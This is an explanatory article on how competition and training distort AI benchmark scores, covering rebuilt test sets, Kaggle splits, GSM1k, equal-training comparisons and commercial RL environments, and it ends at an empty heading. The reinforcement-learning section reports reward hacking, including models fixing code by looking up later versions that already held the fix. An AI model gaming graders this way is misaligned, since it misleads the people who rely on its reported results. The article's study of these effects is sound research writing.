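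Critics doubted that these assurances were enough. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter told Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wanted to see how o3 did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He pointed out that Epoch AI was still working on the holdout set after OpenAI announced its result, and that OpenAI owned the statement of every problem Epoch AI wrote. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

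That goes too far, because none of these critics shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the o3 score may have been accurate. The stronger complaint is that outsiders couldn't check the score when it mattered. Access can also help a developer that keeps its promise not to train on the problems, since its researchers can learn what kind of mathematics the test covers and look for similar material. Chen and colleagues' basic game gives every developer the same costs, but a company that owns most of the questions can prepare for them at a lower cost than its rivals. A sealed set of questions would limit this advantage only if the company paying for the benchmark couldn't see them either.

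## New test sets: what survives years of competition

The most direct way to check whether competition has distorted a benchmark's results is to build the benchmark a second time. Researchers collect new items by following the original procedure, run existing systems on them, and compare the new scores with the old. Developers can't have adapted those systems to items that did not yet exist. If every score falls but the ranking holds, the old scores were too high but still ranked the systems correctly. However, the new items may be harder, which would lower scores just as overfitting to the old test would.

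### ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built twice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, they drew candidate images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and kept 2,000. Two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr, considered only photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals, and hired workers through the same online labour market.

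Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and a category such as "goldfish", and selected every picture that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it, which is high for a clear picture of a goldfish and low for a murky pond. The team also showed the workers some original ImageNet pictures, then chose ten new pictures per category with a matching spread of frequencies. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 60% and 80%, so did four of the ten new ones. With 1,000 categories, that made 10,000 pictures.

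The table shows how some of the models did.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
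| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. With five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model dropped from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed. Those that changed places at the top of the ImageNet ranking had originally scored within a few tenths of a point of each other.

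### Overfitting or harder pictures?

The fall in a model's accuracy has three possible sources:

$$A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}=(A_{\text{old}}-A)+(A-A')+(A'-A_{\text{new}})$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the measured accuracies, $A$ is the accuracy over all the pictures the original process could have supplied, and $A'$ is the same for the new process. The first bracket is overfitting, the second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 pictures, luck accounts for about one point. Nobody can observe $A$ or $A'$, so nobody can separate overfitting from difficulty using a single model's scores.

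Recht and colleagues therefore compared how much earlier and later models lost on the new test sets. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most. They tended to lose the fewest percentage points. A model that scored one point higher on the old test tended to score about 1.7 points higher on the new CIFAR-10 pictures, or 1.1 points higher on the new ImageNet ones.

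Some of this pattern comes from the percentage scale. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which every picture has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill $s$. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a share between 0 and 1. Making all the pictures harder by the same amount moves every classifier the same distance down the curve, so the order stays the same. But near the top of the scale that distance costs fewer percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the distance works out at 0.45 for both the best network and the random-features model, although one lost 2.9 points and the other 12.5. On ImageNet it is 0.36 for PNASNet and 0.31 for AlexNet. So the later models were not really sturdier. The CIFAR-10 figures still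 count against overfitting that grew with each round of tuning, while the ImageNet figures leave room for a little of it.

The team also found direct evidence that difficulty mattered by building two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. One used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and the other used the ten most-selected pictures in each category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the first and 2.1 points higher on the second, while on the matched set it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, but the rule for choosing them changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the range covered by nearly all the convolutional networks (the standard design for images) that came after AlexNet.

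This was puzzling because the matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the gap to the matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). They compare it to flipping each coin in a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of fair coins ten times, then discarding every fair coin that lands tails. The remaining coins in both piles have the same record, but the fair ones will soon start landing tails.

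Votes from ten workers are noisy. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures for clarity, so an ImageNet picture with seven votes out of ten was probably better than its score suggested, while a raw Flickr picture with the same score was probably worse. When Engstrom and colleagues collected about 40 judgements per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias shrank the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

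The correction leaves much less room for overfitting, but it also weakens one argument against overfitting. Each point gained on the old ImageNet pictures now corresponds to a gain of 1.01 points on the new ones, down from 1.13, with a margin of 0.09, so there is no longer clear evidence that later models improved more on new pictures. The remaining 3.6-point drop could be overfitting, some other difference between the pictures, or noise that the correction missed, since some workers select pictures more readily than others. Recht and colleagues had already conceded that reusing the test might have inflated all the scores by a similar amount, which would overstate the models' accuracy without changing their ranking.

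### Splitting a test at random

Splitting a test set at random avoids arguments about whether the new test items are harder. Kaggle randomly divides each contest's test items between the public leaderboard and the private final ranking. If the split is fair, neither part is harder, and a gap between the two scores comes from either overfitting or luck.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined 120 such contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In all but five of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy as the metric, the average gap was within about two points, and the public score was too low about as often as too high. Even among the top tenth of submissions, overfitting was typically less than one point. The results show nothing like the inflation from a majority vote of random guessers, even though the busiest contest drew 35,000 submissions. The five exceptions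 had tiny test sets or splits that were not random. One had a public test of only 90 items, and another used brain recordings from seven people. The paper suggests 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will reuse.

Individual teams can still overfit. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the leaderboard by semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). For this reason, *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, grades them against the private rankings. Luck also affects first place more than any other position. On a text-search leaderboard described in *MS MARCO* (2021), the top public entry would rank third or fourth on average on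 the private queries, but there were only 45 of these, compared with 5,793 public ones.

### A dataset that shares only ImageNet's size

Rebuilt tests and random splits check finished models on more items of the same kind. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the *designs* that won on ImageNet would also have won on a very different dataset. Their dataset has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, like the version of ImageNet they compare it with, but the two share almost nothing else. Its categories, such as "cleats" and "batter", do not appear in ImageNet and have little to do with one another. Software picked the pictures from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels, so they are noisier than ImageNet's.

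Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs from scratch on this dataset, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranged from AlexNet to networks that appeared after the ImageNet competition ended. Their accuracy ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but they ranked in the same order on both datasets. The relative gains were also similar, with the best design right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet on each dataset.

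The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. This is better evidence that competition on ImageNet produced something of general use than a rebuilt test set provides. It suggests that researchers chasing scores on ImageNot would have settled on the same designs. But Salaudeen and Hardt chose the nine for their impact, which they judged by whether popular software libraries offered them. A design that only raised ImageNet scores would probably never have reached those libraries. The nine also span a decade of large improvements, so their order was more likely to hold than that of nine designs with similar scores. Salaudeen and Hardt mention an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues that retrained models on smaller, older datasets. Accuracy on those datasets correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy, but the rankings did not fully carry over.

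### Does the order hold for language models?

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, still treats the survival of these rankings as surprising. The rankings come from a period when competitors mostly trained on the same data, which developers of language models no longer do.

The closest counterpart to the ImageNet experiment is GSM1k, a test modelled on GSM8k, the school mathematics test that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write new word problems without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. The team also matched the number of steps and the size of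 the answers to those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

The team tested how well the new problems matched the old ones more thoroughly than the ImageNet team could. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which predate GSM8k or at least its likely presence in training data, did about equally well on both tests. If a model scores much lower on the new test, harder problems are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

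Some models' scores fell by up to 8 points, while others' did not fall. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on both sets. These uneven drops could change the ranking, unlike on ImageNet, where models with similar old scores lost similar amounts and so stayed level. On GSM8k, two models that both scored 80% could be as much as 8 points apart on new problems, depending on who had trained them. Zhang and colleagues also found large drops among little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, the models its readers would have been most likely to pick.

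Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. Memorised answers explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, a sign that they had seen it before, tended to lose more points, but the relationship was loose. One model family had a few GSM8k problems in its training data and showed almost no overfitting. A model trained with automatic feedback on its reasoning steps was among the most overfitted, though there was little sign that it had seen the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers also collected training material that resembled the test, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores.

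The strongest models may have avoided overfitting because they could solve the problems without leaked answers. Better data filtering is a less plausible explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A leaked answer raises the score only on a question the model would otherwise get wrong, so a model that can solve 95% of a test unaided can gain at most five points from leaks. The good result for leading models in 2024 may therefore be partly due to how easy the test had become for them, and might not hold on a test they find hard.

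More recent studies have used software instead of people to write the questions. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven MMLU subjects from source documents and ran eight models on both versions. Ranked by their average scores across the seven subjects, the models came out in exactly the same order. Results for individual subjects agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.38 between old and new scores. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks and found a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The overall order seems to hold when the questions change, but these results give little support for choosing a model because it did best in a single subject such as biology.

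High agreement between rankings may also be weaker evidence about a benchmark than it appears. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked 29 models on tests written in a local language and on translations of MMLU into the same language. For three of the local tests, the two rankings agreed closely and had the same top five models. Agreement was lowest for SwedishFacts. The paper warns that matching rankings do not make one test a valid substitute for the other, and asks whether translated MMLU predicts anything beyond a model's size and its command of the language. Large models beat small ones on almost any test, so rankings that include both will keep much the same order even if the tests have little else in common.

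Comparing models with nearly equal scores is a stricter check. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for questions that favour one family of models over others of similar strength. The same pattern appeared in a separate group of models on every benchmark it examined, so it is not just noise. A benchmark maker who happened to include more of those questions could give that family a small advantage. On one benchmark, Winogrande, the pattern caused no more reversals among near-tied models than expected, so the advantage does not always change which model comes first.

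### Wrong some of the time

A model can also do worse on a new version of a question for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Suppose model X scores 90% on an old test and 82% on a fresh one, and always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. The fresh test reveals that its old score was inflated. Model Y scores 90% on both tests but gets a different tenth of the questions wrong each time. Repeating the same questions would show that, although its score is accurate, it answers the same question correctly four times in a row only about 66% of the time.

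Rewording a benchmark's questions can show whether models answer erratically or are familiar with the original wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased benchmark questions. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but the paper concludes that scores on the original wording may overstate what the models can do. If models were merely erratic, they would score higher on the paraphrases about as often as lower. Consistently higher scores on the original wording suggest that models are familiar with it, unless the paraphrases are less clear.

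*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, was designed to measure consistency directly. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. The wording, objects or layout change within a family, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 fell far more.

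This drop is not evidence of overfitting. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each of four questions right will get all four right about 89% of the time, even if it has never seen anything like them. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original prompt of each family from scratch, and the exam has no older, heavily used version to compare scores with. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text. That points to a weakness in how the models process images.

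Scores on this exam depend on how its makers chose the questions, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The best models' scores of 96% to 98% therefore don't measure the share of easy questions in general that they can answer. Kelly and colleagues also say they want to "measure and raise" reliability, which makes the exam a target as well as a measure from its first day. They have published about a fifth of the prompts, and Google launched a public hackathon alongside the exam (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*).

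### What a faithful copy inherits

A new test set built by the same method as the old one repeats that method's flaws. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, according to an estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. A photograph of a desk might show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but only one counts as correct. A model could gain points by learning which object ImageNet's labellers tend to name. If the new set's labellers tend to make the same choices, the model will keep those points and its place in the ranking, even though it is no better at recognising objects.

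In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by choosing pictures from their captions alone. Models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. The original's workers had looked at each picture before accepting it, which favours typical examples, and researchers had long suspected that its pictures were stereotyped and too simple. The 2019 rebuild could not have exposed this bias, because its workers also chose pictures by looking at them. Salaudeen and Hardt report that accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, which deliberately varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects. That is more than three times the fall on the 2019 rebuild.

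GSM1k has the same limitation. Its problems use only basic arithmetic and have positive whole numbers as answers, to match GSM8k. A model that does equally well on both did not just memorise the GSM8k problems, but neither test can show whether it would notice that a problem leaves out a number needed to solve it.

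## Training experiments: what happens when the test becomes the lesson

New test items expose a model that has memorised old answers, but they reveal much less about a model that has practised the same kind of question. To study the effect of practice, researchers have to change the training itself. They train a model on material that resembles a test, then score it on that test and on others. The training may have taught the model something useful elsewhere or only how to take the test, and researchers can't tell which from a leaderboard.

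### Equal lessons before the exam

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into chatbots, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report practices that bring training closer to the tests. Some developers added examples of requests and good responses to the pretraining text. The developer of StableLM 2 rewrote part of its text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared benchmark results from different mixtures of training text.

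Newer models might also score higher for the simple reason that their developers spent more on computing. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c)+\theta N+r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing used in pretraining, $c$ is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing. They then fine-tuned every model on the same material and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems.

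As a check, they also made copies of the older models, gave only the copies this practice, and compared them with the originals.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
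| The same, after equal further training | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Practice alone could therefore produce a lead like that of the newer models. Equal practice removed that lead and also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, the models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the largest move was 16. ImageNet's rankings were far more stable, but its competitors had roughly equal preparation.

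The newer models had learned, in part, how to answer multiple-choice questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually don't show the model a list of options. Whichever of the four possible answers the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice. Scored that way, newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with all four options listed, as in MMLU, a large lead appeared. When MMLU was scored by the probability of each answer instead, the newer models' lead disappeared. So the newer models hadn't necessarily learned more facts. The results also count against leaked answers as the main explanation, since a memorised answer should help in either format.

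There was no such check for GSM8K, so the result is harder to interpret. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems learns the expected form of an answer, but it probably learns some mathematics too. If the developers of newer models had included similar problems in pretraining, those models may really have been better at mathematics at release. The older models' later success shows that they could catch up with further training, not that they were already as good.

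A lack of practice can also hide ability. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance until pretraining reached about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers have called such sudden improvements "emergent" and worried that nobody could predict them from smaller models. When the models first trained on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to improve at about $6\times10^{20}$ operations, the scale of a model with 410 million parameters. A score of 25% on four-option questions could mean that a model knows nothing about the subject or that it hasn't learned to pick a letter.

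### What a model could do and what it does

Researchers could avoid this adjustment if they knew what each model had been trained on. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most developers publish no figures on how much of a test appears in their training data, and outsiders can't measure it without access to the data. Even full figures on overlap would leave out training on similar questions. If researchers give every model the same training, they don't need to know what each was trained on before.

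Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 versions, then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

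Conflicting rankings are a practical problem for anyone choosing a model. The paper's first author, Zhang (2026), points out on a personal website that a developer may pick a different model depending on which benchmark they use. The problem can remain even when users consult the benchmark closest to their needs, an option that leads some people to see the conflicts as useful. Before the training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only weakly, at 0.55, so a user who wanted a model for mathematics would still have had trouble choosing. Afterwards they agreed at 0.84.

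Zhang and colleagues say their rankings reflect a model's "potential". After equal training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. That factor may be largely scale, since the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size and pretraining were among the main differences left between them.

One objection to measuring a model's potential is that most people use a chatbot as its developer trained it, and they benefit if the developer prepared it well. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. Their method suits customers who plan to train a model further, such as an insurer choosing which openly available model to fine-tune on its own claims.

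Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend equal preparation by comparing it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. The comparison is persuasive for a race, where the result is the point, but less so for language models, which people want for uses other than answering MMLU questions. An evaluator loses nothing by cancelling out the effect of practice at picking a letter from four options, since that skill is of little use to most customers. But skill at mathematics or following instructions is part of what customers pay for, so cancelling out the effect of practice there would hide a real difference between products.

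The method also has practical limits. The evaluator must be able to train the models. The 61 in the study were all downloadable and had no more than 14 billion parameters, so they did not include the leading commercial products. Each benchmark also needs suitable training material, and the choice of material affects the scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by over 16% depending on the collection.

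Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. The single question teaches the model the expected form of an answer. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. This can still help if the model tends to give the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. The model practises on the benchmark's own questions, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

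Wang and Heckel used the method to question reported gains in reasoning. Several research groups had further trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, and their versions led the original by an average of 27 points. When Wang and Heckel applied the method to every version, the lead almost disappeared. One exception was a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's worked answers and kept a consistent advantage.

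This may understate what the other groups achieved. The 27-point figure comes from scores in published papers, whose test conditions may have differed, whereas Wang and Heckel ran the later comparison themselves. Their treatment, a short course of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, is also close to the training whose value they were questioning. The original model's success after the course shows that much of the gain required little training, but not that the model could reason equally well without it.

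Wang and Heckel also tried their method on a clinical diagnosis benchmark that has no training set. They report low scores before applying the method and accuracy comparable to doctors' afterward. That difference could be serious for a hospital, which should expect the lower score if it installs the model as released. The higher score is useful if the hospital intends to adapt the model.

### When the scoring rule becomes the reward

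Wang and Heckel trained models on a benchmark's questions to measure the models better. AI companies do something similar on a much larger scale to make models more capable. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, some at AI companies and others at the firms that supply them with training environments.

An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the setting that determines what those actions do. It might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, a travel website or a folder of computer code. A task adds a written goal and a grader, which is usually automatic. In the spreadsheet, the goal could be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one.

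Those are also the parts of a benchmark. A company that runs the grader and publishes the result is using the task as a test, but if it uses the same result to adjust the model, the task becomes a lesson. It can also save the successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. One employee of an environment supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks.

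The demand supports a substantial industry. Interviewees said that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each and that contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. If a supplier also published a benchmark drawn from an environment it had sold, the buyer's models would already have trained in that environment, and outsiders couldn't tell.

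A grader that works well enough for testing may be dangerous in training. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task. The strength of the push that training gives to attempt $i$ is

$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward for the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and the grader gives each a 1 or a 0. If four succeed, each success gets a push of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all of them succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

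Now suppose the task is too hard for the model, but one of the 16 attempts tricks the grader into awarding a 1. That attempt gets a push of about +3.9, more than twice what each of the four honest successes got. On a benchmark, this would add about six points to the score for that task, but in training it makes the model more likely to exploit the same fault again. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. One said that a "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". For instance, models asked to repair software had looked up later versions of the code that already contained the repair.

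The formula also explains why companies want tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A benchmark for tracking progress needs tasks in a similar range, since a task that all models pass or all models fail can't show which models are better.

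Some developers check their training tasks for overlap with the tests whose results they plan to report. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on training models to use a computer's command line, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The search isn't meant to remove the wider resemblance between command-line training and command-line tests, since that resemblance is the reason for doing the training.

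### Practising on the test itself

If training tasks and test tasks are very alike, it may hardly matter which of them a model practises on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this directly. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then scored both on the test questions. Their Oracle Performance Gap is the advantage of the copy that practised on the test, as a share of its score:

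$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model's only feedback is whether its own attempts were right, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it is trained to reproduce supplied answers. The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains healthcare questions.

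| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement, training questions | Reinforcement, test questions | Supervised, training questions | Supervised, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 35.5% | 52.2% |

With reinforcement learning, practising on the test questions gave this model an advantage of less than 1% on each of the four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that the advantage was also small with a different training algorithm, another family of models and other subjects. They conclude that doing well on unseen questions from the same benchmark is no longer enough to show that a model can generalise.

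One could read the same numbers as good news. The model learned as much from the training questions as from the test questions, so its gain didn't come from memorising answers. Even after practising on the MATH test questions, it got about a quarter of them wrong. This is partly because reinforcement learning never shows the model a correct answer, and the model learns nothing from a question it always fails. A near-zero gap therefore shows that the two sets of questions are interchangeable for this kind of training, but not how far the skill extends beyond them.

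The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is weaker than it looks. Fine-tuning on the test questions did give a large advantage, but on three of the four benchmarks the model ended up no better than before it. On MATH the model got worse, even though it had been trained on the test answers. Something in the fine-tuning probably harmed the model generally, so the results are a poor standard for how much a model should gain from seeing a test.

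To find out how far the skill extends, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on problems increasingly different in meaning. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the untrained model.

| Model | Closest problems | 2nd group | 3rd group | 4th group | Most distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
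| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Each group had only 80 problems, so the losses in the most distant group amount to two or three problems and could easily be chance. The steady decline in benefit across both models is better evidence. Ordinary practice helped most on similar problems and no longer helped on the most distant group. A benchmark whose training and test questions come from the same source would have shown only the gain.

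Average scores can hide differences too. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on MATH problems from a single difficulty level, and the models' average scores across all levels were between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the model trained on that level beat the others by an average of 9.1 points, while the equivalent lead on the easiest problems was 2.6 points. Each model had already practised on the test problems at its own level, so these leads reflect both familiarity with the problems and skill.

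In another test, researchers changed the rules of mathematics, for example by telling a model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but only 41.2% under the changed rules. In one case it applied the usual order instead of the new one. This result shows a weakness, but not that reinforcement learning caused it, because a model without that training might do just as badly.

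### Lessons that carried over

The strongest evidence that an environment can teach a model skills that are useful outside it comes from Surge AI, which sells training environments and so has a commercial interest in the result. Surge AI built Corecraft, a simulation of customer support at a fictional computer parts shop. A model must search records of customers, orders and products, apply the shop's policies and write a reply, with 23 software tools available. The company's researchers designed Corecraft for both testing and training (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*).

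They trained GLM 4.6, an openly available model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. The model went through the tasks once, making 16 attempts at each. Another language model judged each attempt against a list of expert-written requirements, and the reward was the share of requirements met. The published score is stricter, since a task counts as passed only if the model meets every requirement.

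| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 150 tasks kept out of training | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Parallel, calling several tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple, calling one tool | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 programs | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The rise on the retail benchmark is not very surprising, because that benchmark, like Corecraft, tests customer service. Toolathlon is a harder test of whether the training carries over to other work, because its 108 tasks include managing computer servers and grading students' assignments, which Corecraft doesn't cover. The model also became more reliable on Toolathlon, solving 17.6% of the tasks on all three tries, up from 9.3%.

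The paper's examples suggest how this could happen. Before training, GLM 4.6 was inconsistent at finding orders placed within 30 days of a support request. Afterwards it compared the dates explicitly and discarded orders outside the window, a habit that would help with almost any set of records. The trained model also took more steps per task on Toolathlon, an average of 33 compared with 28, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough checking.

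Mehta and colleagues attribute the wider gains to the environment's realism, its variety and its expert-written requirements, but the experiment can't confirm this. It involved one training run of one model, with no comparison model trained in a cheaper or less realistic environment. Any decent practice with software tools might have worked as well. They list such comparisons as future work.

Training on Corecraft tasks changed how models ranked on Corecraft itself. GLM 4.6 started eight points behind Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 33.5%, and finished three points ahead after training on 1,000 tasks. GLM 4.6 really did improve, but the new ranking compares it with a model that Mehta and colleagues tested without further training.

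### Notes that helped with only one task

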